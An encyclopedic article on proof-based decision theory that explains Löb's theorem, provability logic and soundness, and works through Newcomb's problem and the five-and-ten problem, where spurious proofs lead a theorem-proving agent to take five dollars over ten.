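# Proof-Based Decision Theory: Löb's Theorem, Soundness Axioms and an Agent's Reasoning About Its Own Action

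## Programs, formal systems and Löb's theorem

Proof-based decision theory studies agents that choose by proving theorems. The agent is a computer program with access to its own source code and the source code of its world. It searches a formal system, such as Peano Arithmetic or the set theory ZFC, for proofs of what follows from each available action, and it takes the action with the best proved result. The field grew out of posts on the web forum LessWrong around 2010. Vladimir Slepnev set out an early formal version in 2010 in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. He credited Vladimir Nesov's idea of "ambient control" and the theories behind it, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. In both theories, an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its own algorithm wherever that algorithm runs.

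Most of the trouble in proof-based decision theory comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Because of it, a proof-based agent can prove that a bad action is the best one available, and make that statement true by acting on it. In the standard example, the five-and-ten problem, an agent offered either five dollars or ten takes the five. The known repairs work only if the formal system proves no falsehoods, or nearly none, and a consistent system cannot prove that about itself.

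### The agent and the world as programs

A textbook decision problem includes a function that gives an outcome for each action, and the agent picks the action with the best outcome. Proof-based decision theory does not supply this function. It represents the world as a program U() that takes no input and returns a number, the utility. U()'s code contains a call to the agent, a program A() that also takes no input and returns an action. Both programs are deterministic, so each has only one possible output. Nesov calls them constant programs in *Controlling Constant Programs*, and he grants that controlling one seems meaningless at first because nothing in it can vary. The theory therefore studies how U()'s output depends on A()'s, in the sense of which value of U() follows from a given value of A().

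Slepnev's later post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), built on an idea he shared with Nesov, uses Newcomb's problem as its example. A predictor has set out two boxes. The small box holds $1,000. The big box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the big box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the big box alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). As a program:

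```
def U():
    big = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0   # the prediction
    if A() == 1:                       # the actual choice
        return big
    return big + 1000
```

The prediction is another call to A(), and because A() is deterministic, both calls return the same value. A reader can derive from these lines that A()=1 implies U()=1000000 and that A()=2 implies U()=1000, without reading the source code of A(). Other world programs can be more convoluted. In the discussion under the post, Slepnev points out that the agent isn't told where its copies are in U(). If the agent can prove that a convoluted world program is equivalent to the simple one, it can reason from the simple one.

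To reason about A() and U() the agent needs their source code, and a program that contains its own text seems impossible. The quotation would have to contain a quotation of itself, and so on forever. The way out is to store a template with a gap in it, and to fill the gap with a quotation of the template when the program runs. In Python two lines are enough:

```
t = 't = %r\nprint(t %% t)'
print(t % t)
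```

The first line stores a string. The second prints that string with a quoted copy of itself inserted at `%r`, so the output is exactly the two-line program. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. An agent can rebuild its own text in the same way and pass it to a proof search instead of printing it. It can also insert that text into a stored template of U() to obtain the world's text.

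### What a formal system proves

A formal system has a language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. A program can check whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A program can therefore check any proof, and it can list all the proofs of a system one after another. Here S is the system in which the agent searches for proofs, and S ⊢ φ means "S proves φ".

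Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms give the basic facts about successor, addition and multiplication, together with induction: if a formula holds of 0, and holds of x+1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. Induction supplies one axiom for each formula, so there are infinitely many axioms, but a program can recognise them all. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is far stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes it as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics. The natural numbers can be represented as sets, and under that translation ZFC proves everything that PA proves.

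Both systems use classical logic, in which "P implies Q" means only "not P, or Q". The implication is therefore true whenever P is false. Suppose that A() in the program above returns 1. Then "A()=2 implies U()=1000" is true, and so is "A()=2 implies U()=42", or the same sentence with any other number. If S proves that A() does not return 2, it also proves all of these sentences. Such implications carry no information about what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise, so a decision procedure that relies on them has to get that information from somewhere else.

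Any sentence Q follows from a sentence P and its negation. This is called the principle of explosion. P implies "P or Q", and "P or Q" together with "not P" implies Q. A system that proves a contradiction therefore proves every sentence, including every claim about which action is best.

### Provability as a sentence of arithmetic

The language of PA refers directly only to numbers, not to programs or proofs. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to code formulas and proofs as numbers, much as computers now store text as zeros and ones. We can code a program's run the same way, as a list of its successive states. "A()=1" then becomes the arithmetic sentence "some number codes a run of A() that ends with output 1." For an ordinary program that halts, PA proves the true sentence about its output with a proof that follows the run step by step.

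Checking a proof is also a computation, so there is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x codes a proof in S of the formula with code y. The sentence "some x satisfies Prf(x, code of φ)", usually abbreviated □φ, expresses that φ is provable in S. The claim S ⊢ φ is made about S from outside it, while □φ is a sentence about numbers that S can prove, refute or leave open. The two are true in the same cases, but S may be unable to prove that they are, and most of what follows depends on this limitation.

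When S is PA or ZFC, Prf written in the standard way has three properties called the derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a first version in 1939, and Löb later simplified it.

- Necessitation: if S ⊢ φ, then S ⊢ □φ.
- Distribution: S ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- Iteration: S ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Necessitation holds because a proof of φ has a code number, and S can verify by calculation that this number passes the test. Distribution holds because joining a proof of φ → χ to a proof of φ and adding χ as the last line gives a proof of χ, and S can prove this. Iteration amounts to the argument for Necessitation, formalised inside S. This formalisation takes about a dozen pages of tedious work, according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*.

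The remaining tool is the diagonal lemma, the arithmetical counterpart of a quine. It states that for every formula C(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that S ⊢ D ↔ C(code of D). Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, spells out the construction for the case he needs. Let sub(m, n) be the code of the formula obtained by replacing the variable a with the number n in the formula with code m. Let k be the code of the formula C(sub(a, a)). Substituting k for a puts the formula's own code into it, as the Python program puts a template's quotation into the template. The result is the sentence C(sub(k, k)). By definition, sub(k, k) is the code of this sentence, so the sentence is the required D.

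People often describe D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution here, because the lemma shows only that D and the statement that D has C are provably equivalent in truth value, not that they have the same meaning. Proofs about agents use only the equivalence.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether S proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that S ⊢ H ↔ □H. Gödel had shown that a consistent S cannot prove a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. The answer for H is much less obvious, because H could consistently be true and provable or false and unprovable. Löb showed that S does prove H, using a more general statement suggested by his anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

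Löb's theorem: if S ⊢ □φ → φ, then S ⊢ φ.

For the proof, assume S ⊢ □φ → φ. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is the code of a provable sentence, then φ". This gives a sentence ψ with S ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Then:

1. S ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → φ). This is the left-to-right half of the equivalence.
2. S ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). Necessitation puts a box around line 1, and Distribution moves the box inward.
3. S ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). Distribution again, on the right-hand side.
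4. S ⊢ □ψ → □φ. Iteration supplies the □□ψ that line 3 asks for.
5. S ⊢ □ψ → φ. The assumption leads from □φ to φ.
6. S ⊢ ψ. Line 5 is the right-hand side of the equivalence for ψ.
7. S ⊢ □ψ. Necessitation, from line 6.
8. S ⊢ φ. Lines 5 and 7 together.

The reasoning follows a well-known paradox. Let B be "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If B is true, then Santa Claus exists. That is what B states, so B is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Löb's own paper ends with a version of this argument. Graham Priest compares the paradox with Löb's theorem in an essay for Inference (2021). The step from "φ is true" to φ seems available for every sentence, which leads to the absurd result. The corresponding step for provability, from □φ to φ, is available only where S proves it, and Löb's theorem shows that S proves it only for those φ that S proves anyway.

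Priest finds this odd, because every sentence □φ → φ is true if the axioms of S are true. He would prefer an arithmetic that proves all of these sentences. Such systems exist, but they are inconsistent, and they avoid explosion by using a logic in which modus ponens, the step from P and "P implies Q" to Q, can fail. PA and ZFC have modus ponens, and Löb's theorem applies to an agent that searches for proofs in either.

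The theorem matters for agents because their actions depend on what S proves. Suppose A() begins by searching the proofs of S and returns 1 if it finds a proof that A() returns 1. S can then derive □(A()=1) → A()=1 from the program's text, so S proves A()=1 by Löb's theorem. The search finds a proof, and the agent returns 1 whether or not 1 is a good action.

S also proves the formalised version of Löb's theorem about itself, S ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Let χ be this implication, and assume both □χ and □(□φ → φ) inside S. Iteration gives □□(□φ → φ) from the second assumption, and combining this with □χ by Distribution gives □□φ. Distribution applied to □(□φ → φ) gives □□φ → □φ, so □φ follows. Hence S ⊢ □χ → χ, and Löb's theorem gives S ⊢ χ.

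### Consistency and soundness

Let ⊥ be a contradiction such as 0=1. The sentence ¬□⊥, usually written Con(S), states that S proves no contradiction. Since "not P" is equivalent to "P implies a contradiction", Con(S) is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If S proves Con(S), then S proves □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem with ⊥ for φ, S proves ⊥. A consistent S therefore does not prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it holds even for consistent systems that prove falsehoods. *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant* (Popescu and Traytel, 2021) presents a computer-checked proof of the theorem that does not assume soundness.

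A proof of Con(S) in S would be poor evidence that S is consistent, because an inconsistent S proves every statement, including Con(S). Adding Con(ZFC) to ZFC as an axiom gives a stronger system that proves ZFC is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency. *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes how this step can be repeated to produce an endless series of stronger systems.

The result depends on how one writes "provable" as a formula. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant that counts a proof of φ only if no smaller number codes a proof of "not φ". If S is consistent, the same sentences are provable in the ordinary sense and in Rosser's. Yet S proves that no contradiction is provable in Rosser's sense. The argument above does not apply to his formula because it does not satisfy the derivability conditions.

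A consistent system proves no contradictions, but it can still prove many false sentences. These are easiest to sort by their logical form. A Σ1 sentence, such as "this program halts" or □φ, states that some number passes a test which a program can complete in finite time. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, by a proof that names the number and writes out the test. The negation of a Σ1 sentence, such as "this program never halts", states that no number passes the test. If a system containing PA proved a false sentence of this form, some number would pass the test, so the system would also prove that it does, and would be inconsistent. Consistency is therefore enough to guarantee that every "never halts" theorem of such a system is true.

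A consistent theory can prove that a program halts when it in fact runs forever. One example is the theory formed by adding to PA the axiom ¬Con(PA), "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, but the new theory is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. The new theory proves that a program halts if the program lists the proofs of PA and stops at the first proof of 0=1. It also proves, for each particular number n, that this program has not halted by step n. These results don't contradict each other, because no single proof can run through all the numbers. Any structure that satisfies the theory contains extra, "infinite" elements beyond the ordinary numbers, and one of them serves as the code of the supposed proof of 0=1. The theory also proves its own inconsistency, since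 every proof in PA is also a proof in it. With □ now standing for provability in this theory, the theory therefore refutes □⊥ → ⊥.

A system is Σ1-sound if it proves no false Σ1 sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is the same as 1-consistency, which logicians can define without mentioning truth. Σ1-soundness is weaker than full soundness, which requires everything the system proves to be true. For example, PA together with the axiom "PA proves some false Σ1 sentence" is not fully sound, because that axiom is false, but all its Σ1 theorems are true, by another application of the second incompleteness theorem.

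To state its own soundness in a single sentence, "for every φ, if S proves φ, then φ is true", a system S would need a formula True(x) that holds of exactly the codes of true sentences. Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth shows that no such formula exists in S's own language. If one existed, the diagonal lemma applied to "not True(x)" would yield a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. S can therefore express its full soundness in its own language only through infinitely many sentences □φ → φ, one for each φ. By Löb's theorem, S proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ.

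By Tarski's theorem, no single sentence of set theory states that everything ZFC proves about sets is true. But ZFC can define truth for arithmetical sentences from the bottom up, because the natural numbers form a set. An equation is true if both sides have the same value, "not φ" is true if φ is not, and "for all x, φ(x)" is true if φ(n) is true for every natural number n. We write Sound(S) for the sentence of set theory stating that every arithmetical sentence the system S proves is true. ZFC proves Sound(PA), because the set of natural numbers satisfies every axiom of PA and the rules of inference preserve truth. Here ZFC serves as an outer theory, in which a person or a predictor reasons about an agent whose own proof search uses some other system. If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove Sound(ZFC), because Sound(ZFC) implies Con(ZFC).

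### The halting oracle

S need only be arithmetically sound for an agent's theorems about A()=a and U()=u to be true, because these are statements about computations, and computations can be coded as numbers. The same holds for an agent with a halting oracle, an idealised device that correctly reports whether a given program halts, although no computer could run such an agent. Much of the theory uses a halting oracle because no program can decide for every sentence whether S proves it. A program can list the proofs and stop when it finds the right one, but if there is no proof it will run forever. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses the oracle only to check whether S proves a given sentence, by checking whether a search for a proof of that sentence would halt.

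If A()'s text calls an oracle, A() is no longer an ordinary program, and A()=1 is in general no longer a Σ1 sentence, but it is still a sentence of arithmetic. It states that there is a finite record of a run ending in output 1, such that wherever the oracle answers "yes" in the record, some number codes a proof of the queried sentence, and wherever it answers "no", no number does. A formula of arithmetic can define the sentences that S fails to prove, even though no program can list them, and this is enough for Sound(S) to apply.

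The oracle changes what S can prove about the agent. By explosion, a contradiction in S would make every sentence provable. S can prove this, i.e. S ⊢ □⊥ → □φ for any φ. By contraposition, ¬□φ implies Con(S). If S proved even one sentence unprovable, it would prove its own consistency and would then be inconsistent. So a consistent S never proves that the oracle's answer to a question is "no". A proof in PA can establish the output of an ordinary halting program by tracing its run. When an agent's action depends on a "no" from the oracle, a proof in S cannot trace the run past that answer, and A()=a may be true but unprovable in S.

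## How an agent decides by searching for proofs

The basic proof-based agent has a fixed list of actions. For each action a, it looks for a proof in S of a sentence "A()=a implies U()=u", where u is a particular number, and then it takes the action with the highest u. In Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the agent goes through every proof up to a maximum length and considers all the implications it finds, even if they give several values of u for one action. In outline:

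```
def A():
    best_a, best_u = 1, -infinity        # 1 is the default action
    for each proof in S up to the length limit:
        if it proves "A()=a implies U()=u" and u > best_u:
            best_a, best_u = a, u
    return best_a
```

The search always ends, because there are only finitely many proofs up to a given length. A() examines the text of U() but never runs it, so U() can call A() without starting an endless loop. If the search finds no implication of the right form, the agent needs a default. Slepnev left the choice of default open and suggested a random action or zero.

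### From updateless decision theory to proof search

The idea began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that introduced updateless decision theory. Dai asked what follows if the agent's program returns one output rather than another. Some consequences are easy to trace, because any program that calls the agent's program receives its output and continues from there. Dai also counted consequences for programs that never call the agent's program but are logically connected to it, such as a differently written program that always gives the same output, or one that returns only the first bit of that output. The theory treats the physical universe as another program that contains the agent.

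Dai's agent works out these consequences with a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which assigns probabilities to the ways the programs might run. The agent then maximises expected utility. Dai did not specify the subroutine and described reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

An "updateless" agent still weighs the cases that its observations have ruled out. In one of Dai's examples, the agent has $100 and a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. An agent that sees heads and then considers only that case keeps its $100. Dai's agent considers both cases. If the prediction is reliable, giving leaves it with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. The program A() takes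 no input, so it has no observations to update on. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) reintroduces observations by having A() return a policy, which assigns an action to each possible observation.

Nesov contributed ambient control, the idea that an agent controls its world from every place where its decision has consequences that it can infer. In *Controlling Constant Programs* he traces this idea to Yudkowsky's suggestion that a decision can affect the world through other points besides the agent's actual location. In Dai's theory, the agent finds those points itself by inference. Slepnev replaced Dai's unspecified subroutine with proof search, first in an algorithm for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and then in the general form above.

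### Newcomb's problem worked through

Slepnev's 2010 program for Newcomb's problem adds up what the agent finds in the two boxes. Action 1 is again to take the big box alone, and action 2 is to take both:

```
def U():
    return (1000000 if A() == 1 else 0) + (1000 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

The first term is the big box and the second is the small box.

Suppose A()=1. The first test succeeds and adds 1,000,000, and the second fails and adds nothing, because 1 is not 2. So A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000. Suppose instead that A()=2. The first test fails and the second adds 1,000, so A()=2 implies U()=1,000. S can derive both implications in a few steps from the text of U() and the fact that A() has at most one output.

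The agent takes one box if S is consistent and the length limit is high enough for the search to reach both derivations. The highest u the search finds, u\*, is then at least 1,000,000, and the agent returns the corresponding action, a\*. Both programs halt, so S can prove what each returns by tracing its run. S therefore proves A()=a\* and, since the search found a proof of "A()=a\* implies U()=u\*", also proves U()=u\*. If U() returned anything else, S would prove two different outputs for U() and be inconsistent. U() therefore returns u\*, which is at least 1,000,000. Taking both boxes would make it return 1,000, so the agent takes only the big box.

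Slepnev calls the reason this works "very weird". Most of the agent's theorems have false antecedents, but the agent makes the antecedent of the theorem it acts on true by taking that action. The argument requires the search to reach the real implications. An agent that settles for the first proof it finds for each action can be misled by a spurious proof, which is valid only because the agent does not take that action.

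A commenter under the post asked why the agent couldn't use the same argument to prove that it will not take both boxes, and from that prove that taking both boxes yields a billion. The argument assumes that S is consistent, and a consistent S does not prove Con(S). S can prove A()=1 by tracing the agent's run, but that run includes checking every proof up to the limit, so the resulting proof is too long for the agent to find. If a proof of A()=1 were short enough to leave room for the few extra steps, the agent would find a proof that taking both boxes yields a billion, and would take them. S would then prove both A()=1 and A()=2, so a consistent S has no such short proof.

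### Why the world program takes no argument

In the program above, both calls to the agent are in plain view. Nesov considers a version in which the predictor runs a program P() of its own:

```
def U():
    return (1000000 if P() == 1 else 0) + (1000 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

P() gives the same output as A(), but its source code may be very different. If S proves P()=A(), the two derivations need only one extra step, and the agent again takes one box. Without that equation, S can derive from A()=2 only that U() returns either 1,000 or 1,001,000, so the agent has no definite value to compare.

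Several readers asked why the agent needs proofs at all. It could rewrite U() as a function of the action, run the function once for each action, and choose the action with the highest value. One commenter under the 2010 post suggested tabulating the results in this way, and another suggested replacing every call to A() with a constant. Slepnev admitted that his method adds little to this when the calls are easy to identify. But the agent isn't told where its copies are, which was also his answer to a similar proposal under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. It has to separate A() from the rest of U() itself, and there is more than one way to do that. It could replace A() and leave P() alone, or it could replace both:

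| Calls replaced by the action | Value for action 1 | Value for action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A() only, if P() returns 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | both boxes |
| A() only, if P() returns 2 | 0 | 1,000 | both boxes |
| A() and P() | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | big box alone |

Each rewriting gives the correct output of U() when we insert the agent's actual action. If the agent replaces only A(), it prefers taking both boxes whatever P() returns, and gets 1,000 instead of the million. Causal decision theory reasons this way. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, the theory varies the agent's action and holds fixed whatever the action does not cause, including an earlier prediction. Nesov worries that a world program with an explicit action parameter encourages the same mistake, because it marks only one of the two routes from the decision to the outcome. He recommends inserting A() into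 the parameter, forgetting where it went, and making the agent recover every dependence from the resulting constant program.

One commenter suggested fixing this by having the agent first look for proofs that other programs in U() are equal to A(), and then replace all of them together. That gives the right answer here, but it already relies on proof to find the copies, and it covers only programs with exactly the same output. Suppose the predictor's program returned 2 whenever A() returned 1, and 1 whenever A() returned 2, and U() filled the big box when that program returned 2. There would be no copy to replace, but S could still derive the value of U() from each supposition about A(). Soares and Fallenstein count this as an advantage of proof search, because the agent needs no separate procedure for locating itself in the world. Proving an implication already requires doing so. However,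 the agent is stuck wherever S has no such proof, for instance in a world with real randomness.

S can prove that two rewritings of U() give different values for an action only if it can also prove that the agent does not take that action. Suppose S proves U()=f(A()) and U()=g(A()), along with f(2)=1,001,000 and g(2)=1,000. Then A()=2 implies that U() has two different values, so S proves A()≠2. In Newcomb's problem, f could be the rewriting that leaves P() unchanged. To prove f(2)=1,001,000, S has to prove P()=1, and if it also proves P()=A(), it can prove A()=1.

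### What the implications claim

Nesov uses the term "moral arguments" for proved statements that give the agent a reason to act. In Newcomb's problem, the moral argument for taking one box is "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000, and A()=2 implies U()=1,000". The agent finds a proof of this statement and takes action 1. The second implication is then true only because its antecedent is false. The first has a true antecedent, so the agent's choice of action also determines that U() returns 1,000,000.

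The agent's program takes the step from moral argument to action, and that step can't simply become an axiom of S. A commenter under Slepnev's post proposed such an axiom: if A()=a implies U()=u, A()=b implies U()=v, and u is greater than v, then A() is not b. A reply showed that it leads to a contradiction. In Newcomb's problem, the axiom gives A()≠2. Then A()=2 implies U()=1,000,000,000, because the antecedent is false. Applying the axiom to this implication and "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" gives A()≠1, so no action is left. The axiom applies to every true implication, including those that are true only because their antecedent is false, whereas the agent's program responds only to implications that its search has found.

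An agent can choose badly even if it relies only on true statements, as another commenter showed. Let U() return 1,000 if A()=1 and 5 otherwise. Suppose that a source the agent trusts supplies the statements "A()=1 implies U()=1" and "A()=2 implies U()=5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, so both statements are true, the first because its antecedent is false. The commenter was objecting to the idea of testing Dai's "mathematical intuition" by how much probability it assigns to false statements, since a subroutine could pass that test and still lead the agent to the worse action. Requiring a proof is stricter, because S can derive "A()=1 implies U()=1,000" from the text of U() and so could prove "A()=1 implies U()=1" only if it also proved A()≠1.

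In a deterministic world the agent takes exactly one action, so every implication about the others is vacuously true because its antecedent is false. Slepnev's title refers to this difficulty. In his sense, an agent "could" take an action if it can derive consequences from supposing that it does, without discovering that the supposition is false. If the search finds "A()=1 implies U()=5" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000", we can conclude that the agent takes action 2 and gets 1,000. We cannot conclude that it would have got 5 by taking action 1, and a commenter on the post doubted that this claim has any clear meaning outside the algorithm.

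Slepnev limited his result to an agent's reasoning about itself and warned that the same method would "fail miserably" for reasoning about another agent. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program whose only instruction is to return Low, in a world where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA easily proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. A proof search can then select Med as the program's best choice, although High is better. Because of such cases, Soares and Fallenstein doubt that logical implication is the right account of "what would happen if". An agent that examines its own program avoids the problem only if, before it has properly evaluated an action, its search finds no proof that it will reject that action.

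## The five-and-ten problem and spurious proofs

The five-and-ten problem is the simplest case in which a search turns up a proof that the agent will reject an action before the agent has properly evaluated it. The agent can take five dollars (action 1) or ten dollars (action 2), and it cares only about the money:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 5
    return 10
```

S can derive "A()=1 implies U()=5" and "A()=2 implies U()=10" from this text in a few steps, and an agent that compares these two implications takes the ten dollars. But if S proves that the agent takes action 1, it also proves "A()=2 implies U()=0", because the antecedent is false. An agent that finds this spurious proof before the proof of "A()=2 implies U()=10" compares 5 with 0 and takes the five dollars. Its action makes the antecedent false, so nothing contradicts the spurious proof.

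The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes the same circular reasoning informally. The agent knows that it optimises for money, so it infers that if it chose the five dollars, they would have to be worth more than the ten. It therefore chooses the five. According to the entry, whether a particular algorithm is vulnerable depends on what it can deduce about itself.

### The derivation by Löb's theorem

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, derives the failure for an agent that has a halting oracle and uses PA as its S. The agent has a list of possible payoffs for each action. It goes down the list, asks the oracle whether S proves "A()=a implies U()=u", and keeps the first payoff for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the highest payoff kept, or the higher-numbered action if there is a tie. Suppose that the list for action 1 begins with 5 and the list for action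 2 begins with 0. The derivation has nine lines, and the two with an asterisk depend on the order of the lists:

1. S ⊢ A()=1 → U()=5. This follows from the text of U().
2. S ⊢ □(A()=1 → U()=5). Necessitation, from line 1.
3. (\*) S ⊢ the agent finds "A()=1 → U()=5".
4. S ⊢ □(A()=1) → □(A()=1). This is trivial.
5. S ⊢ □(A()=1) → □(A()≠2). A() has only one output.
6. S ⊢ □(A()=1) → □(A()=2 → U()=0). A false antecedent implies anything.
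7. (\*) S ⊢ □(A()=1) → the agent finds "A()=2 → U()=0".
8. S ⊢ □(A()=1) → A()=1. The agent compares 5 with 0.
9. S ⊢ A()=1. Löb's theorem, from line 8.

Benson-Tilsen concludes from the soundness of PA that the agent takes action 1. With these two lists, the conclusion holds whether or not S is consistent. S proves A()=1, so the oracle answers yes to the first question about each action, and the program returns 1.

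Lines 2 and 6 state only that a proof exists. Lines 3 and 7 state that the agent finds it before any other proof that would have changed the payoff it keeps. This follows because the oracle lets the agent find any proof that exists, and the lists are ordered so that the agent asks about 5 first for action 1 and about 0 first for action 2.

If we could always go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it", the same argument would prove that the agent takes the ten dollars. S proves "A()=2 implies U()=10". If S proves A()=2, it also proves "A()=1 implies U()=0". An agent that found these two implications would take action 2, so Löb's theorem would give S ⊢ A()=2, which contradicts line 9. At least one of the two arguments must therefore fail if S is consistent. With the lists above, this second argument fails because the agent asks about a payoff of 0 for action 2 before it asks about 10.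 To prove that the agent reaches the question about 10, S would have to prove that the oracle answers "no" to the earlier question, and a consistent S never proves that a sentence is unprovable.

Benson-Tilsen works out what happens for every order. For each action, the agent keeps either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. The reason is that if S proves a wrong payoff for an action as well as the right one, it proves that the agent does not take that action. It then proves every payoff for it, including the first on the list. The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and the first entries. Applied to five and ten, his theorem implies that the agent takes the five dollars exactly when the first payoff it tests for action 2 is below 5 and also below the first payoff it tests for action 1:

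| First payoff tested for action 1 | First payoff tested for action 2 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | five dollars |
| 10 | 0 | five dollars |
| 0 | 0 | ten dollars |
| 10 | 10 | ten dollars |

In the third row the agent makes the right choice for a bad reason. S can prove that if A()≠1 is provable, the agent keeps 0 for action 1 and at least 0 for action 2, and so takes action 2. By Löb's theorem S proves A()≠1, and the agent rejects the five dollars because it has a spurious proof that they are worth nothing. Benson-Tilsen also shows that an order guarantees the best action, whatever the true payoffs are, if and only if every list starts with the highest possible payoff.

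### A program that supplies the spurious proof

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs threaten updateless decision theory, and Nesov and a commenter called orthonormal asked for a formal example. Slepnev (2012), writing as cousin_it, supplied one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent receives a proof from another program instead of searching for one itself, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid.

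In his first attempt the agent received a proof P that a certain action was best for A(P). Such a proof would have to contain its own text, and no proof is long enough for that. Slepnev therefore added a program Q() that generates the proof. The proof can then mention the short program Q() instead of quoting itself:

```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(P):
    if P is valid and its conclusion has the form
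       "A(Q())=a implies U()=u, and A(Q())≠a implies U()≤u":
        # P has shown that a is best
        return a
    otherwise decide by some other means
```

Let X be the sentence "A(Q())=1 implies U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 implies U()≤5". In effect, X states that action 1 is best. Q() goes through the proofs in S until it finds a proof of X, then returns that proof.

Suppose that S proves X. Then Q() eventually finds a proof of X and passes it to the agent, which verifies the proof and returns 1. U() therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is true because its antecedent is false. So if X is provable, X is true. This argument uses only the text of the three programs, so S can carry it out too, which gives S ⊢ □X → X. By Löb's theorem, S ⊢ X. Q() therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent takes the five dollars.

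Every step of the proof follows from the axioms of S, and X is true. In a comment on the post, Nesov attributed the problem to two features of the design. First, Q() ignores natural proofs, such as a proof that action 2 yields 10, and accepts only a proof of X. Second, the agent acts on whatever Q() returns. Together these make the provability of X imply its truth, so Q() finds its proof instead of running forever. Slepnev concluded that an agent can't rely on just any source of valid proofs, because they can lead it to take arbitrary actions.

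Q() is malicious by design, but Slepnev warned that a badly behaved proof searcher could arise by accident. Suppose U() runs a long, complicated computation before returning 10. A natural proof that action 2 is best must follow this computation, which makes it much longer. The spurious proof for action 1 can ignore that branch, so its length hardly changes. A designer might innocently make the searcher start with the actions likely to have short proofs, and the searcher could then find the spurious proof first. If the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same searcher might choose the right action because of a spurious proof.

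### The version in *Embedded Agency*

The best-known statement of the problem comes from Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. Their agent takes the ten dollars by default and looks for a reason to take the five:

```
def A():
    for each proof in S, until time runs out:
        if it proves "A()=1 implies U()=x, and A()=2 implies U()=y"
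           for some x and y in {0, 5, 10} with x > y:
            return 1
    return 2
```

The search can succeed and leave the agent with five dollars instead of ten. Let P be the sentence "A()=1 implies U()=5, and A()=2 implies U()=0". If the search finds a proof of P, the agent returns 1 and receives 5, and both halves of P are true. So the provability of P implies P, and by Löb's theorem S proves P. Demski and Garrabrant require only that the search run for long enough. Strictly, if the search has a time limit, "provable" has to mean "provable within the limit", and the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

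Here S doesn't have to prove which proof the search finds first, because any proof that stops the search makes the agent return 1. But this works only because the program treats the two actions differently, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated". An agent with the five dollars as its default would not have this problem.

This asymmetry can also arise in practical designs. Fallenstein (2013) observes in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that a realistic agent usually can't find the optimal action, let alone prove it optimal. A more practical agent takes a fallback action unless it can prove that an alternative is better. Fallenstein calls such an agent a "meliorizer". A meliorizer whose fallback is the ten dollars has the same structure as the program above and the same weakness.

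Demski and Garrabrant stress that more thinking doesn't correct the mistake. The agent takes the five dollars, so "A()=2 implies U()=0" remains true, and a longer search can't refute it.

### Objections to the argument

A sound S proves no falsehoods, but it can still prove that taking the ten dollars yields nothing, because it proves this only as a material implication. The implication is true, though the English sentence about what the ten dollars would yield may well be false. A reader under Slepnev's post asked whether the construction showed that S was unsound, but later withdrew the comment after noticing that the second half of X is true as soon as the agent takes action 1, whatever U() returns otherwise.

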